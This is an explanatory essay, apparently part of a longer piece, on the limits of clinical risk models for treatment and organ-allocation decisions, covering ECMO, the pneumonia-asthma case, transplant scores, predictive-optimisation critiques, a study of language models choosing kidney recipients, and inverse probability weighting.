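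About two-thirds of the models used facts that doctors knew before ECMO began, so their predictions could be available when doctors decide whether to start it. But they don't show how much ECMO would lower a patient's risk of death. Suppose such a model predicts a 60% risk of death on ECMO for two patients. If the first would have a 95% risk without ECMO and the second a 65% risk, ECMO would help the first far more, even though their predictions are the same. The 60% may also be wrong for patients whom doctors would not normally have put on ECMO. For instance, if doctors kept frail patients off ECMO and the model doesn't record frailty, it will underestimate their risk.

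Pladet and colleagues also found that only 14 of the 58 models had been externally validated, and that the two tested most often had average AUCs between 0.66 and 0.70. A larger sample or a better AUC would not make the models fit for choosing who starts ECMO, because the data would still lack patients who went without it. The reviewers recommend including those patients and adding the start of ECMO as a variable. With treatment as a predictor, however, the new model could mislead in the same way as PREDICT unless researchers deal with the confounding.

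Researchers still propose these models for treatment decisions. Another review, *Predictive models in extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)* (Giordano, Bottio and colleagues, 2023), calls prognostic scores essential for choosing which patients should start ECMO. *Outcomes and prediction of mortality in patients requiring prolonged veno-arterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (2026) presents a model that predicts death within a year for patients still on ECMO after a week. It suggests that the model may help doctors decide whether to continue, if it passes external validation. These patients had at least received ECMO, but whether they died within a year also depended on when doctors chose to stop it, so the model doesn't predict the risk of death if support continues.

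Van Geloven and colleagues' preprint cites a similar case from transplant medicine, a model that predicts death in hospital after a heart transplant in American children. Researchers fitted it to children who had received a heart, yet some have suggested using it to decide who should join the waiting list. The model leaves out the risk that a child on the list may die before a heart arrives, as well as the child's prospects without a transplant. The UK's post-transplant model, M2, also had to be fitted to people who had received a liver. The problem is smaller for M2 because the scheme uses it only for patients whom a transplant team has already accepted, and pairs it with a forecast of survival without a transplant.

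### Ignoring treatment: the pneumonia study

In the third approach, researchers leave treatment out of the model and keep everyone in the data, so the model predicts risk under past care. The pneumonia study mentioned earlier is the standard warning against using that risk to decide on treatment, although the study itself described much of the difficulty.

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) tried to identify as many patients as possible who could safely be treated at home, where they would be more comfortable and their care would cost less. They had records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and about 11% of these patients had died. They built models from 9,847 of the records using eight methods, including logistic regression, neural networks and a program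 that learned simple rules, and tested the models on the other 4,352.

Among the 30% of patients the models ranked as safest, fewer than 1.5% died. For the safest 10%, about 435 people, most of the models wrongly predicted survival in no more than two cases. The models looked ready to help doctors decide whom to send home, if judged only on how well they identified survivors.

But every patient in the records had been in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which they called a pragmatic choice. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have tested this assumption, but they thought it would be unethical because it would send home some severely ill people who needed a hospital.

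According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the problem was that the rule-learning program had found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Caruana recounts in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers asked the project's doctors about this, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals had probably admitted these patients at once, perhaps directly to intensive care, and the treatment had worked. In slides from a 2017 talk, Caruana added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

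If intensive care kept the patients alive, sending them home would be dangerous, but if they did well partly because they came in early, they would keep some of that advantage at home. The intensive care explanation came from the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma, not from a measurement of the care these patients received. It is still convincing, because the alternative, that asthma protects people from dying of a lung infection, is implausible.

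The team had planned a clinical trial, and neural networks were the leading candidates because they were the most accurate models. On one set of pneumonia data, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they couldn't inspect the networks for others like it. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk.

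The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also wrongly learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. Caruana and colleagues later built a more accurate model that was still readable, and again found that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too, and the researchers suspected that these were examples of the same problem.

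A readable model makes these errors easier to find, but editing it doesn't turn its output into a prediction under intervention. Setting the weight on asthma to zero treats asthma as harmless, though Caruana and colleagues believe patients with asthma are at much higher risk outside hospital. A positive weight would be better, but we can't tell from the records how large it should be. Even if the asthma weight were perfect, the model would predict everyone else's risk in hospital, but the decision was whether to send them home.

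### Statins started after the prediction

QRISK3 has a milder form of the same problem, because its risks reflect the statins that some people started during the ten years of follow-up. A patient's treatment status at the outset doesn't reveal this, because someone untreated on the day of the prediction may start a statin two years later.

Van Geloven and colleagues don't estimate how far QRISK3's figures are from the untreated risk. Their objection is more serious if the gap is large. An error of half a percentage point would rarely change what a doctor should do, while the error in the pneumonia case could have killed people.

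### When risk under past care is good enough

Risk under past care is the right figure for some purposes. A hospital estimating how many intensive care beds it will need next winter should predict outcomes under the care it expects to give. A patient with no decision pending may want to know what usually happens to people in the same position. In their preprint, van Geloven and colleagues accept ordinary models for planning care and for offering patients psychological support. Risk under past care can also guide decisions about a new drug. If nobody in the records took the drug, the model already gives the risk without it, provided that other care stays the same.

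*Clinical decision support for ExtraCorporeal Membrane Oxygenation* (Pladet, Luijken and colleagues, 2023), written by several of the ECMO reviewers, argues that not every treatment decision needs a counterfactual prediction. According to the paper, the risk of death without ECMO is not always informative, because doctors often start ECMO to save a life. A model that predicts the risk under current ECMO policy could help instead, if its builders describe that policy in detail.

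The first half of this argument is sound. If a patient will almost certainly die without ECMO, the doctor needs only the risk of death with it. But the risk under current policy can include deaths among patients who did not get ECMO. Suppose that risk is 70% for two groups of patients. In the first group, everyone gets ECMO and 70% die. In the second, 40% get it, of whom a quarter die, and the other 60% go without and all die (0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 100% = 70%). ECMO helps the second group far more than the 70% suggests. A description of the policy would show that only 40% of that group received ECMO, but not how many of those patients died.

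Defenders of ordinary models have a better case where few people start treatment or where the treatment has a modest effect. If treated and untreated people with the same recorded characteristics were otherwise alike, and treatment began at the outset, then

risk without treatment = predicted risk / (1 − share treated × relative reduction in risk).

The table applies this to a predicted risk of 10%.

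| Share of similar patients treated | Untreated risk if treatment cuts risk by 25% | Untreated risk if treatment cuts risk by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.1% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 10.5% | 11.9% |
| 50% | 11.4% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 27.8% |

The left-hand column roughly matches the situation with preventive drugs, though the errors there would be even smaller if many people started treatment late. The lower right-hand corner is closer to the pneumonia study. Van Geloven and colleagues' demand is therefore most urgent when doctors use a low predicted risk as a reason to withdraw an effective treatment that most similar patients have been getting.

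Developers who think the distortion in their own model is small can check by counting how many people at each level of predicted risk started treatment during the study, and when. They need counts at each level, not just an overall average, because doctors may treat few people in general but most of those near the decision threshold. Developers can then combine these counts with the treatment's effect in trials to roughly estimate each patient's untreated risk, and see how many patients would cross the threshold if the model used that risk.

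A more direct test compares the predictions with what happened to people who remained untreated, after a statistical correction for how they differed from treated people. Van Geloven recommends checking calibration this way separately for each treatment option. The placebo group of a trial can also be used if its members resemble the patients for whom doctors will use the model. An ordinary calibration check can't show whether the predictions are accurate for untreated people, because the patients in the test data have usually had the same mix of treatments as those in the data used to build the model.

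### What a causal prediction has to assume

Predictions under intervention are harder to justify than ordinary ones. A hospital can check an ordinary forecast by waiting to see what happens, but it can never observe how a patient would have fared under an option it didn't choose. Researchers who work from records therefore have to assume that the records include every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others, and that patients of every kind had some chance of each option. The option must also mean the same thing in the records as in the new decision. Treatment at home with daily visits from a nurse, for example, is not the same as treatment at home without them. Randomised trials mostly remove the problem of unrecorded reasons for treatment, but they are often small and exclude many of the patients whom doctors see.

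Pladet, Luijken and colleagues warn against underestimating the work needed to predict the outcome of each treatment option, and noted in 2023 that researchers had not agreed on how to measure the accuracy of such predictions. Critics can fairly add that a wrong figure labelled "risk without treatment" may do more harm than one correctly labelled "risk under past care", because doctors will trust it when deciding whether to treat. Van Geloven and colleagues answer that a doctor who uses an ordinary model to choose a treatment is already making an unstated causal assumption. Cooper and colleagues, unusually, stated their assumption explicitly, so later readers could dispute it.

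The new approach would not have worked with the pneumonia records either. They included no one treated at home, so no statistical method could have used them to estimate the risk of home treatment. By van Geloven and colleagues' standard, a model built on those records alone should not have been used to decide who went home, however accurate it was. Doctors would still have had to choose, using their own judgment of what home treatment would do. Cooper and colleagues planned to predict the outcome of both home and hospital treatment, using records that another pneumonia study had already collected from patients treated in each place. But the patients treated at home were presumably mostly those whom doctors had considered well enough to be there.

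## The case for limiting what predictions may decide

Even if a transplant service could perfectly predict how long each patient would survive with and without a transplant, it would still have to decide whether to favour the patient closest to death or the one with the most to gain, and how much a young person's later years should count. Some critics therefore want the public to agree on a score's aim before anyone uses it. Some would also exclude certain predictions from the decision, such as whether a patient will start drinking again.

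### The argument against predictive optimisation

The broadest version of this view applies beyond medicine. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and basing decisions about them on those predictions. They object that this turns a question of policy into a question of accuracy. A committee that writes the rules for a waiting list has to argue about need and fairness, whereas when a developer picks one outcome to predict, the formula that predicts it best becomes the policy.

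The researchers went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight of the most consequential. The eight include tools for deciding which defendants to hold before trial, which families to investigate for child abuse, and whom to hire. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight.

| Flaw | A medical example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Models built only on ECMO patients don't show who needs ECMO |
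| The outcome predicted is not the one that matters | ImpactPro, a US tool for finding patients with the greatest health needs, predicts their healthcare costs |
| The model's data differ from the people it is used on | MELD became less accurate as the causes of liver failure changed |
| Some outcomes are hard to predict | A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an AUC of 0.63 in an outside study, after its maker, Epic, had claimed 0.76 to 0.83 |
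| Errors fall unequally on different groups | The original MELD gave women scores that were too low |
| People cannot contest the result | UK patients cannot appeal against their liver score |
| People change their behaviour to suit the score | Under the old US liver rules, admission to intensive care could raise a patient's priority |

All seven flaws can occur in medicine, but the eight case studies are weak evidence of how common they are in that field. Only one of the eight, ImpactPro, selects patients for extra care, and much of the evidence is circumstantial.

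Medicine can also predict deaths, which are much easier to count than crimes. Courts record arrests rather than crimes, so a tool can predict arrests correctly and still be wrong about who commits crimes. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a model with two inputs predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with 137. MELD 3.0 predicts death within 90 days well, but longer forecasts can be less accurate. The American model of survival after a liver transplant ranked patients no better than Epic's sepsis tool.

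Wang and colleagues also argue that technical changes cannot remove the flaws. This is too strong for medicine, where a new formula raised women's liver scores and removing a race term let Black patients recover lost waiting time. But one kind of inequality can remain after any change to the formula. Suppose a well-calibrated model flags patients with a 60% risk of death and doesn't flag those with a 20% risk. One group has 50 patients at each level, and another has 20 at the higher level and 80 at the lower. In the first group 60 patients survive, of whom the model flagged 20, or 33%. In the second, 72 survive, of whom it flagged 8, or 11%. The predictions are correct for both groups, yet survivors in the first are three times as likely to have had a false alarm.

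How much this matters depends on what happens to the people flagged, since a defendant may go to jail while a liver patient moves up the list. Wang and colleagues accept that systems that impose burdens need more justification than those that offer opportunities, though this distinction may not matter to a patient who loses a place to someone else.

In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues conclude that all such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to show how they avoid the flaws. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they instead write that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms". Drug makers already have to show that a new drug is safe and effective before doctors prescribe it, so putting the burden of proof on developers is less radical for a clinical score than for hiring software.

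### Who should get a new hip

Wang and colleagues test their critique on a proposal by Kleinberg and colleagues, who argued that some decisions need only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella just needs to know if it will rain, because the umbrella does not affect the weather. Kleinberg and colleagues thought the same reasoning could improve how patients are chosen for hip and knee replacements. Patients who die within a year get little from the operation, so the researchers built a model to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery, using records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people.

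Wang and colleagues calculated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died. Nearly four in five of the patients who lost their place would have lost it because of a wrong prediction. The researchers doubt that patients would accept this.

That figure doesn't settle the matter, because other people would get those operations and might benefit more. But the model doesn't predict benefit. People have hips replaced to relieve pain and walk better, and a patient in severe pain might reasonably want the operation despite a one-in-five chance of dying within the year. Wang and colleagues object less if only the riskiest 1% would lose their operations.

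### Categories and lotteries

Critics of scores have to offer some other way to choose, since there are not enough organs for everyone. Wang and colleagues suggest broad categories, such as those used for the first covid-19 vaccines in the United States. The authorities announced an order of groups, such as health workers, older people and essential workers, rather than ranking people by predicted risk of death. Health workers came early partly in recognition of the dangers they had faced, which a forecast of death would have left out. People could easily tell which group they were in and argue about the order.

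These categories were partly statistical too. Older people went first because they were more likely to die, so an age band is a crude prediction with one input. Transplant rules that ranked patients by whether they were in intensive care or how long they had been on the list also relied on rough signs of need. Replacing a score with categories may make the rule easier to understand, but it can also make the predictions behind it less accurate.

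Another suggestion is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. For livers, this could do serious harm. In the earlier example of Carol and David, tossing a coin for the first liver would leave a 32.5% chance that one of them dies waiting, compared with 5% if Carol gets it. But a lottery does little harm when the predictions can't reliably show which of two patients would benefit more. If their benefit scores differ by 20 days and each score is typically off by 280, choosing the patient with the higher score is barely better than tossing a coin. The UK liver scheme could draw lots between patients whose scores are close.

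Wang and colleagues concede that a predictive system may be legitimate if no alternative avoids its flaws without causing other serious harm. Ranking patients for liver transplants by urgency has a good claim to that exemption. They also accept that a formal model can make discrimination easier to see. Because MELD's formula was public, researchers could calculate how many points women lost through its use of creatinine, which would have been impossible with the private judgments of hundreds of doctors. A published formula is less help to individual patients unless they can also check their own data and appeal.

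### Predicting who will drink again

Transplant teams already predict how patients will behave. Under UK guidelines, they should select people who are likely to attend follow-up and unlikely to return to harmful drinking. The dispute is over whether such predictions should also affect patients' rank once they are on the waiting list.

In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) compare two patients who are both twice as likely as average to reject a new liver. One patient's immune system is more likely to attack it, and the other patient is unlikely to take the anti-rejection drugs reliably. They argue that if the expected loss is the same, a service that counts the first risk should count the second. They describe a return to drinking as the strongest available predictor of death after a transplant. Leaving behaviour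 out may also be impossible in practice, because facts such as hepatitis C infection, which the UK score has used, are associated with drinking and injecting drugs.

The main objection to using predicted behaviour to allocate livers is that it punishes people for things they haven't done. A patient who dies without a transplant never gets the chance to stay sober. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues agree that it is hard to hold someone responsible for a future act, but defend the practice because better use of livers would save lives. They point out that doctors already use predicted behaviour when they prescribe opioids or detain psychiatric patients. However, those decisions are often meant partly to protect the patient, while a lower place on the liver list protects only other people.

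Their case also depends on accuracy. They cite a model that predicts harmful drinking after a liver transplant with an AUC of 0.692. In an external test, 82% of the patients it flagged did drink harmfully. They compare this model's AUC with about 0.7 for MELD, but that is a low estimate, since MELD 3.0 reached 0.869 on US data. Behavioural models could also move disadvantaged groups down the list if those groups have higher rates of drinking or missed medication. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues reply that medical predictions can do the same, and that a service can monitor results and remove the predictors most closely tied to ethnicity.

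They also surveyed 172 UK adults online. Most thought patients should get priority if they were likely to take their medication (78.6%) or to drink less in future (76.5%). Far fewer would give priority for a low risk of committing crimes (24.7%) or a large expected contribution to society (21.2%). The researchers then randomly gave each person one of two scenarios in which one patient had a higher risk than another. When the immune system caused the higher risk, 91.9% agreed that the lower-risk patient should come first, compared with 69.8% when missed medication caused it.

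This is some evidence that people accept predictions of behaviour that affects the transplant itself. But both scenarios described an AI prediction that was right 90% of the time, and no real model of drinking or medication use in the evidence the paper cites is nearly that accurate, so the survey doesn't show whether people would accept the models that exist. A service could also use a prediction of relapse to offer addiction treatment, which might save the liver without moving the patient down the list.

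### Asking chatbots to choose

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine general-purpose language models invented pairs of patients who needed the same kidney, and compared the models' choices with those of people in earlier studies. They presented the work at a conference in June 2026. Euronews, in *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026), described it as a comparison with doctors, but Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, an article for Penn State University, reports that the people in those studies had no specified medical training.

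In one experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. Each model was given the same 14 pairs of patients 60 times. On average, 17.31% of people's answers differed from the majority choice for the pair. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A second experiment used eight types of patient, who were either young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. The researchers compared the models' choices across all 28 pairs with those of 289 people. People generally favoured the young but sometimes picked an older patient over a young heavy drinker with cancer in remission. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. In a third set of cases, which researchers had designed to divide opinion, the models put more weight than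 people did on years of life gained and less on time spent waiting.

When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people often took it and the models rarely did. Training smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people helped somewhat. When tested on another ten decisions from each person, the best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, making it about as accurate as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. The trained models also began to choose the coin, but mostly in cases where people had not.

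Dickerson and colleagues see the models' consistency as a failure to represent moral disagreement. Their comparison is a little unfair, because it sets many people against one model asked the same question many times, and one person might be just as consistent. The researchers reply that a hospital using a chatbot would also be asking one system repeatedly. Still, consistency is a virtue in an allocation rule, and MELD doesn't decide at random either. A better objection is that nobody had agreed to rank patients by drinking above all else, and a hospital using Llama 3.3 might not know it was doing so.

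The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may choose differently. The researchers don't propose using chatbots to allocate organs, and *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025), another study with hypothetical patients, advises against it.

### When a doctor disagrees with the score

A common compromise is for doctors to consider a model's predictions but make the decision themselves. In *AI in organ transplantation should assist, not decide* (2026), the physician Arthur Lazarus argues that algorithms can rank candidates quickly but people must remain accountable for the result.

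Doctors know things that a score based on blood tests leaves out. They can see that a patient has become frail, developed a fever that makes surgery dangerous this week, or got much worse since the last test. The case for letting doctors override a score is strongest for specific facts like these, which another doctor could check, and weaker when a doctor simply feels that a patient deserves a chance.

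The right to override does little good if doctors rarely use it. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to trust an algorithm's prediction over a human's. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis tool before the outside study found that it performed poorly. This suggests that hospitals trusted the company's figures, but it doesn't show that doctors obeyed the alerts. Dickerson and colleagues worry that a system that never hesitates will make its users too decisive, but they did not test this.

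Staff don't always defer to a model. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use one to help decide which families to investigate, and Wang and colleagues report that the workers often disagree with it. The tool gives no reasons for its scores, so they can't easily tell whether a score reflects something they missed or is a mistake. Workers in that position can't provide much oversight, even where the law requires it.

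Frequent overrides bring back the inconsistency that scores were meant to reduce. Two patients with the same illness may get different treatment because one has a more persistent doctor. US transplant centres already vary a lot in which kidneys they accept, and organ recovery organisations vary a lot in how often they skip people on the list.

In the US, doctors can ask a review board for an exception to a patient's liver score, which is a reasonable middle course. Transplant services could also record every override and the reason for it, then compare outcomes later. If patients whom doctors wanted to move up the list deteriorated faster than others with the same score, the doctors knew something useful, and the next version of the score could include it. If those patients did no worse, the service would have reason to allow fewer overrides.

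### Changing the order in public

The UK's new rule for children's hearts shows how people can challenge a priority order they understand. Few children become donors, so older children and teenagers often depend on adult hearts of a suitable size. Under the old rules, hearts from donors aged 16 or over went to adults first. Urgently ill children waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults, according to The News International, and some spent long periods on mechanical support. After pressure from children's heart specialists and families, and debates in Parliament in late November 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant decided to offer suitable adult hearts to urgently ill children first. It expects children's heart transplants to rise by a third.

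Changing the "adults first" rule will not produce more hearts, so some adults will wait longer. Critics could make their case without analyzing a statistical model, because anyone could understand the rule and compare waiting times. People can contest a rule when it is explicit, but those in charge may not listen, and children were still ranked behind adults for years.

In the United States, public debate changed the kidney allocation rules before they took effect. An early proposal, Life Years From Transplant (LYFT), would have ranked patients by the years of life they were predicted to gain. A strong objection was that LYFT had an AUC of only 0.68, so it would often put two patients in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues report another objection, that LYFT would give people whose kidneys failed when they were young a better chance of a transplant, and so give patients a reason to neglect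 their kidneys. This seems a minor worry, since few people would risk dialysis to move up the waiting list.

Patients, surgeons, statisticians and officials argued over the replacement in public meetings and written comments for about a decade before it took effect in 2014. The compromise limits the use of predicted survival to the best fifth of kidneys. It may save fewer years of life than LYFT would have, but patients had a say in how much weight to give that aim. UK patients had less success with their objection to the liver score's five-year limit.

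## Whether the effect of treatment can be learned from patient records

A randomised trial is the best way to estimate what would have happened to patients if their doctors had chosen differently, because it assigns treatment at random. But few ethics committees would approve a trial that denied half its participants a liver. Transplant researchers therefore usually work from patient records and try to correct for the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others.

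### Correcting for whom doctors chose to treat

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients, 50 with severe disease and 50 with mild disease. Doctors treated 40 of the severe patients and 10 of the mild ones.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Chance of the care they got | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 40 | 16 (40%) | 80% | 1.25 | 50 | 20 |
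| Mild, treated | 10 | 1 (10%) | 20% | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Severe, untreated | 10 | 6 (60%) | 20% | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| Mild, untreated | 40 | 8 (20%) | 80% | 1.25 | 50 | 10 |

Treated patients did better than untreated patients in both the severe and the mild group. Overall, though, 17 of the 50 treated patients died (34%), compared with 14 of the 50 untreated patients (28%). The treatment looks harmful in the overall comparison because doctors mostly treated people who were more likely to die anyway.

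Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by counting each patient as 1 divided by the probability of the care they received. A mild patient had a 20% chance of treatment, so each treated mild patient counts as five people, and the ten of them represent all 50 mild patients. A severe patient had an 80% chance, so each treated severe patient counts as 1.25 people. After weighting, 40% of patients die without treatment and 25% die with it, so the treatment lowers the risk of death by 15 percentage points.

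With only one characteristic, researchers could get the same answer by averaging the death rates of the two groups. Real records contain dozens of characteristics, and few patients are alike in all of them. Researchers therefore fit a model to estimate each patient's probability of being treated, so the answer also depends on that model being roughly right.

Large weights make the result sensitive to the outcomes of individual patients. In this example, only one treated mild patient died. If two had died, the weighted death rate with treatment would have been 30% instead of 25%.

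### What must be true for the answer to hold

Weighting gives the effect of treatment only under three conditions, which statisticians call consistency, positivity and exchangeability. Transplantation puts all of them under strain.

Consistency means that the treatment in the records is the same as the treatment in the prediction. In the records, "received a liver" could mean a liver from a healthy 25-year-old or one from an 80-year-old that several hospitals had turned down. A single forecast of survival with a transplant mixes these cases and may be wrong for the particular liver being offered.

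Positivity means that every kind of patient had some chance of each option. If doctors had treated all 50 severe patients, there would have been no untreated severe patients to compare them with, and weighting could not have fixed that. The pneumonia records did not meet this condition because they included no one treated at home. On a liver waiting list, the problem arises at both extremes of severity, because the sickest patients rarely wait long and surgeons seldom operate on people with very mild disease.

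Exchangeability means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who got the treatment would have done as well without it as those who did not get it. Sceptics doubt this condition most, and the example shows why. Suppose that 15 of the 50 patients with severe disease were frail but nobody recorded this, and that the treatment does nothing for them or for the other 35. With or without treatment, all the frail patients die, and so do one in five of the others. Doctors treated 10 of the 15 frail patients and 30 of the other 35.

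Of the 40 treated severe patients, 10 + 6 = 16 die. Of the 10 untreated ones, 5 + 1 = 6 die. These numbers match the deaths in the table. The same records therefore fit both a treatment that cuts the risk of death in severe disease from 60% to 40% and a useless treatment that leaves it at 44%. Distinguishing between the two requires knowing who was frail, and a larger sample would not help.

Factors missing from patient records can also make a treatment look worse than it is. If surgeons hurry to find a liver for patients who look sicker than their blood tests indicate, the recipients will be at higher risk than their records show, and the estimated benefit of the transplant will be too low.

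Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, list a fourth condition, that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient's outcome. Scarce organs violate this condition because a liver that goes to one patient cannot go to another. Researchers may still be able to estimate what a transplant would do for one person under present practice, but it is much harder to estimate from the same records how a new rule would affect the whole waiting list.

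### Estimating the benefit of a liver on a given day

In *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, Prosepe, van Geloven and colleagues (2026) tried to deal with these problems using Eurotransplant's records. They wanted to know which patients on the waiting list would gain the most life from receiving a particular liver on the day it became available.

A patient's MELD score is a confounder because it affects both their chance of a transplant and their chance of dying. It also changes while they wait. Suppose Karen joins the list with a score of 15, deteriorates to 28 over six months and gets a liver. The transplant removes her from the untreated group just as she becomes likely to die. If researchers account only for her score at listing, life without a transplant will look safer than it is.

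Suppose that Liam's score also rose from 15 to 28, but no suitable liver became available. If patients with his history had a 25% chance of reaching this point without a transplant, researchers count him as four patients: himself and three like Karen. They update this weight as each patient's score changes.

These simple weights are always above 1 and can become very large. One remedy, described in the technical notes in *Inverse Probability Censoring Weights*, is to multiply each weight by the probability that comparable patients would remain without a transplant, estimated from what doctors knew at the start. If half the patients who looked like Liam at the start would still be waiting, his weight falls from 4 to 0.5 / 0.25 = 2.

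The starting point for measuring survival also matters. Livers become available on calendar dates, when some patients have waited a week and others two years. If researchers measure survival from the day each patient was listed, they describe newly listed patients, who differ from the people waiting on a given day. Prosepe and colleagues instead took 120 dates, evenly spaced about five weeks apart, from the start of 2007 to the end of 2018. On each date they included everyone eligible for a transplant, with their latest test results, and measured survival from that day, so one patient could appear many times. To estimate survival with a transplant, they used 1,200 dates, about four days apart, because few patients receive a liver on any one day.

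They treated livers of different quality as different versions of the treatment. Their model of survival after a transplant included the donor's age and cause of death, whether the donor's heart had stopped before donation, how far the liver travelled, and whether it was a "rescue" offer, made outside the normal order. They weighted each recipient by the inverse of the probability that such a patient would receive that liver that day. A fairly healthy recipient counted for more than a very sick one, because healthier patients were less likely to receive a liver.

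For each patient and liver, the benefit was

average survival over the next three years with this liver − average survival over the next three years with no transplant.

Each average is the area under a survival curve, as in the UK's Transplant Benefit Score, but over three years instead of five. Unlike the designers of the UK score, the researchers set out to estimate both curves for the same population, everyone on the waiting list.

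### How well the method worked

Prosepe and colleagues first tested the method on simulated patients, whose true survival with and without treatment they knew. They ran the simulation 200 times, with 2,500 patients in each run, and compared three methods. The simplest used only each patient's health at listing, or at transplant for those who received one. The second used repeated calendar dates without weights, and the third used both.

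The weighted method had the smallest errors. It did best for the sickest patients, for whom the other methods gave poor estimates of survival without treatment. But these patients were a small part of the simulated list, so average error improved only slightly. That average understates the method's value to a service that ranks patients, because the patients near the top of the list matter most.

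The simulation included some deliberate mistakes in the formulas but no hidden confounder. It shows that the weights work when the records include every confounder, but not whether the records of a real waiting list do.

The real data covered 9,868 patients with cirrhosis. Of these, 4,998 got a transplant and 3,013 died before getting one or came off the list because they had become too sick. Patients with higher MELD scores benefited more on average, but the estimated benefit overlapped a lot between scores. Some patients with scores between 20 and 30 had a larger estimated benefit than some with scores between 30 and 40.

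On each date, the researchers compared the patient with the highest MELD score to the patient with the highest estimated benefit. The second patient would gain, on average, 0.46 more years of life than the first over the next three years. Across almost 5,000 transplants, this adds up to as many as 2,300 years of life.

That total is probably too high. The same model picked the patients and estimated their gains, so ranking by benefit was bound to do at least as well as the method it was compared with. Choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates also tends to select patients whose benefit the model has overestimated. And the calculation treats each date separately, although the choice of who gets a liver in March affects who is still alive and waiting in April. Prosepe and colleagues say that a more precise figure would require a full simulation of the waiting list.

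*Survival Benefit‐Based Deceased‐Donor Liver Allocation* (2009), an older American proposal by Biggins, Merion and colleagues, did include a simulation. It ranked patients by the difference in their expected five-year survival with and without a transplant, and estimated that this would save more than 2,000 years of life annually. The ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the MELD ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. Both studies reach similar conclusions, but both depend on estimates of how long patients would have lived if doctors had made the other choice.

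Eurotransplant does not routinely collect sodium, albumin or details of patients' tumours, all of which help to predict survival. If surgeons considered any of these when accepting or declining livers, those factors are also hidden confounders. The analysis covered only some of the patients on the list, and Prosepe and colleagues want any score used in practice to include everyone.

Like the UK score, the researchers' measure compares a transplant today with no transplant ever, although a patient who does not get this liver may get the next one. They suggest adding a forecast of when future livers will arrive, to identify the patients whose expected gain from a transplant will shrink if they wait.

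### A different question about the same patients

The new method builds on *Estimating the average treatment effect on survival based on observational data* (Gong and Schaubel, 2017), which also combined calendar dates with weights. Gong and Schaubel estimated how much longer American liver recipients lived, on average, than they would have without their transplants. This is the effect among the people doctors chose to treat.

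In the example of 100 patients, treatment lowers the risk of death by 20 percentage points in severe disease and 10 in mild disease. The average reduction is 18 points among the 50 patients whom doctors treated, who were mostly severe cases, 12 among the 50 untreated patients, and 15 among all 100. Gong and Schaubel's method is meant to estimate the average among treated patients, which is 18 points here. That average is the right figure for judging what a transplant programme has achieved, but a service choosing the next recipient needs a separate estimate for each patient still waiting.

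Gong and Schaubel's question is easier to answer. The recipients' survival after transplant is on record, so the researchers had to estimate only how long these people would have lived without one. Liver quality does not complicate that estimate, because it has no bearing on survival without a transplant. Prosepe and colleagues needed stronger assumptions, because they had to estimate how long people who never had a transplant would have lived with livers they were never offered.

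Some researchers estimate only survival without a transplant, which is easier than also estimating survival with one. *Dynamic risk assessment by landmark modeling* does this for 113,186 people on the US liver list, using 120 monthly dates and forecasting only three months ahead. Since 59% of these people eventually got a transplant, a longer forecast would rely more heavily on the weights. The short forecast is safer, but it measures urgency and cannot show who would gain the most from a transplant.

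### Checking a prediction when only one outcome is seen

Once a patient has been treated, researchers cannot directly check a prediction of what that patient's risk would have been without treatment. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review that found 13 studies of predictions under intervention, none of which had assessed how accurate the predictions were.

Checking predictions only in patients who never got the treatment can make a model look wrong when it is accurate on average. Suppose a model doesn't include severity and predicts a 40% risk of death without treatment for all 100 patients in the example, which is correct on average. Only 28% of the untreated patients died, because most of them had mild disease, so the model would appear to overestimate the risk. With inverse probability weights, the observed figure becomes 40%, which matches the prediction.

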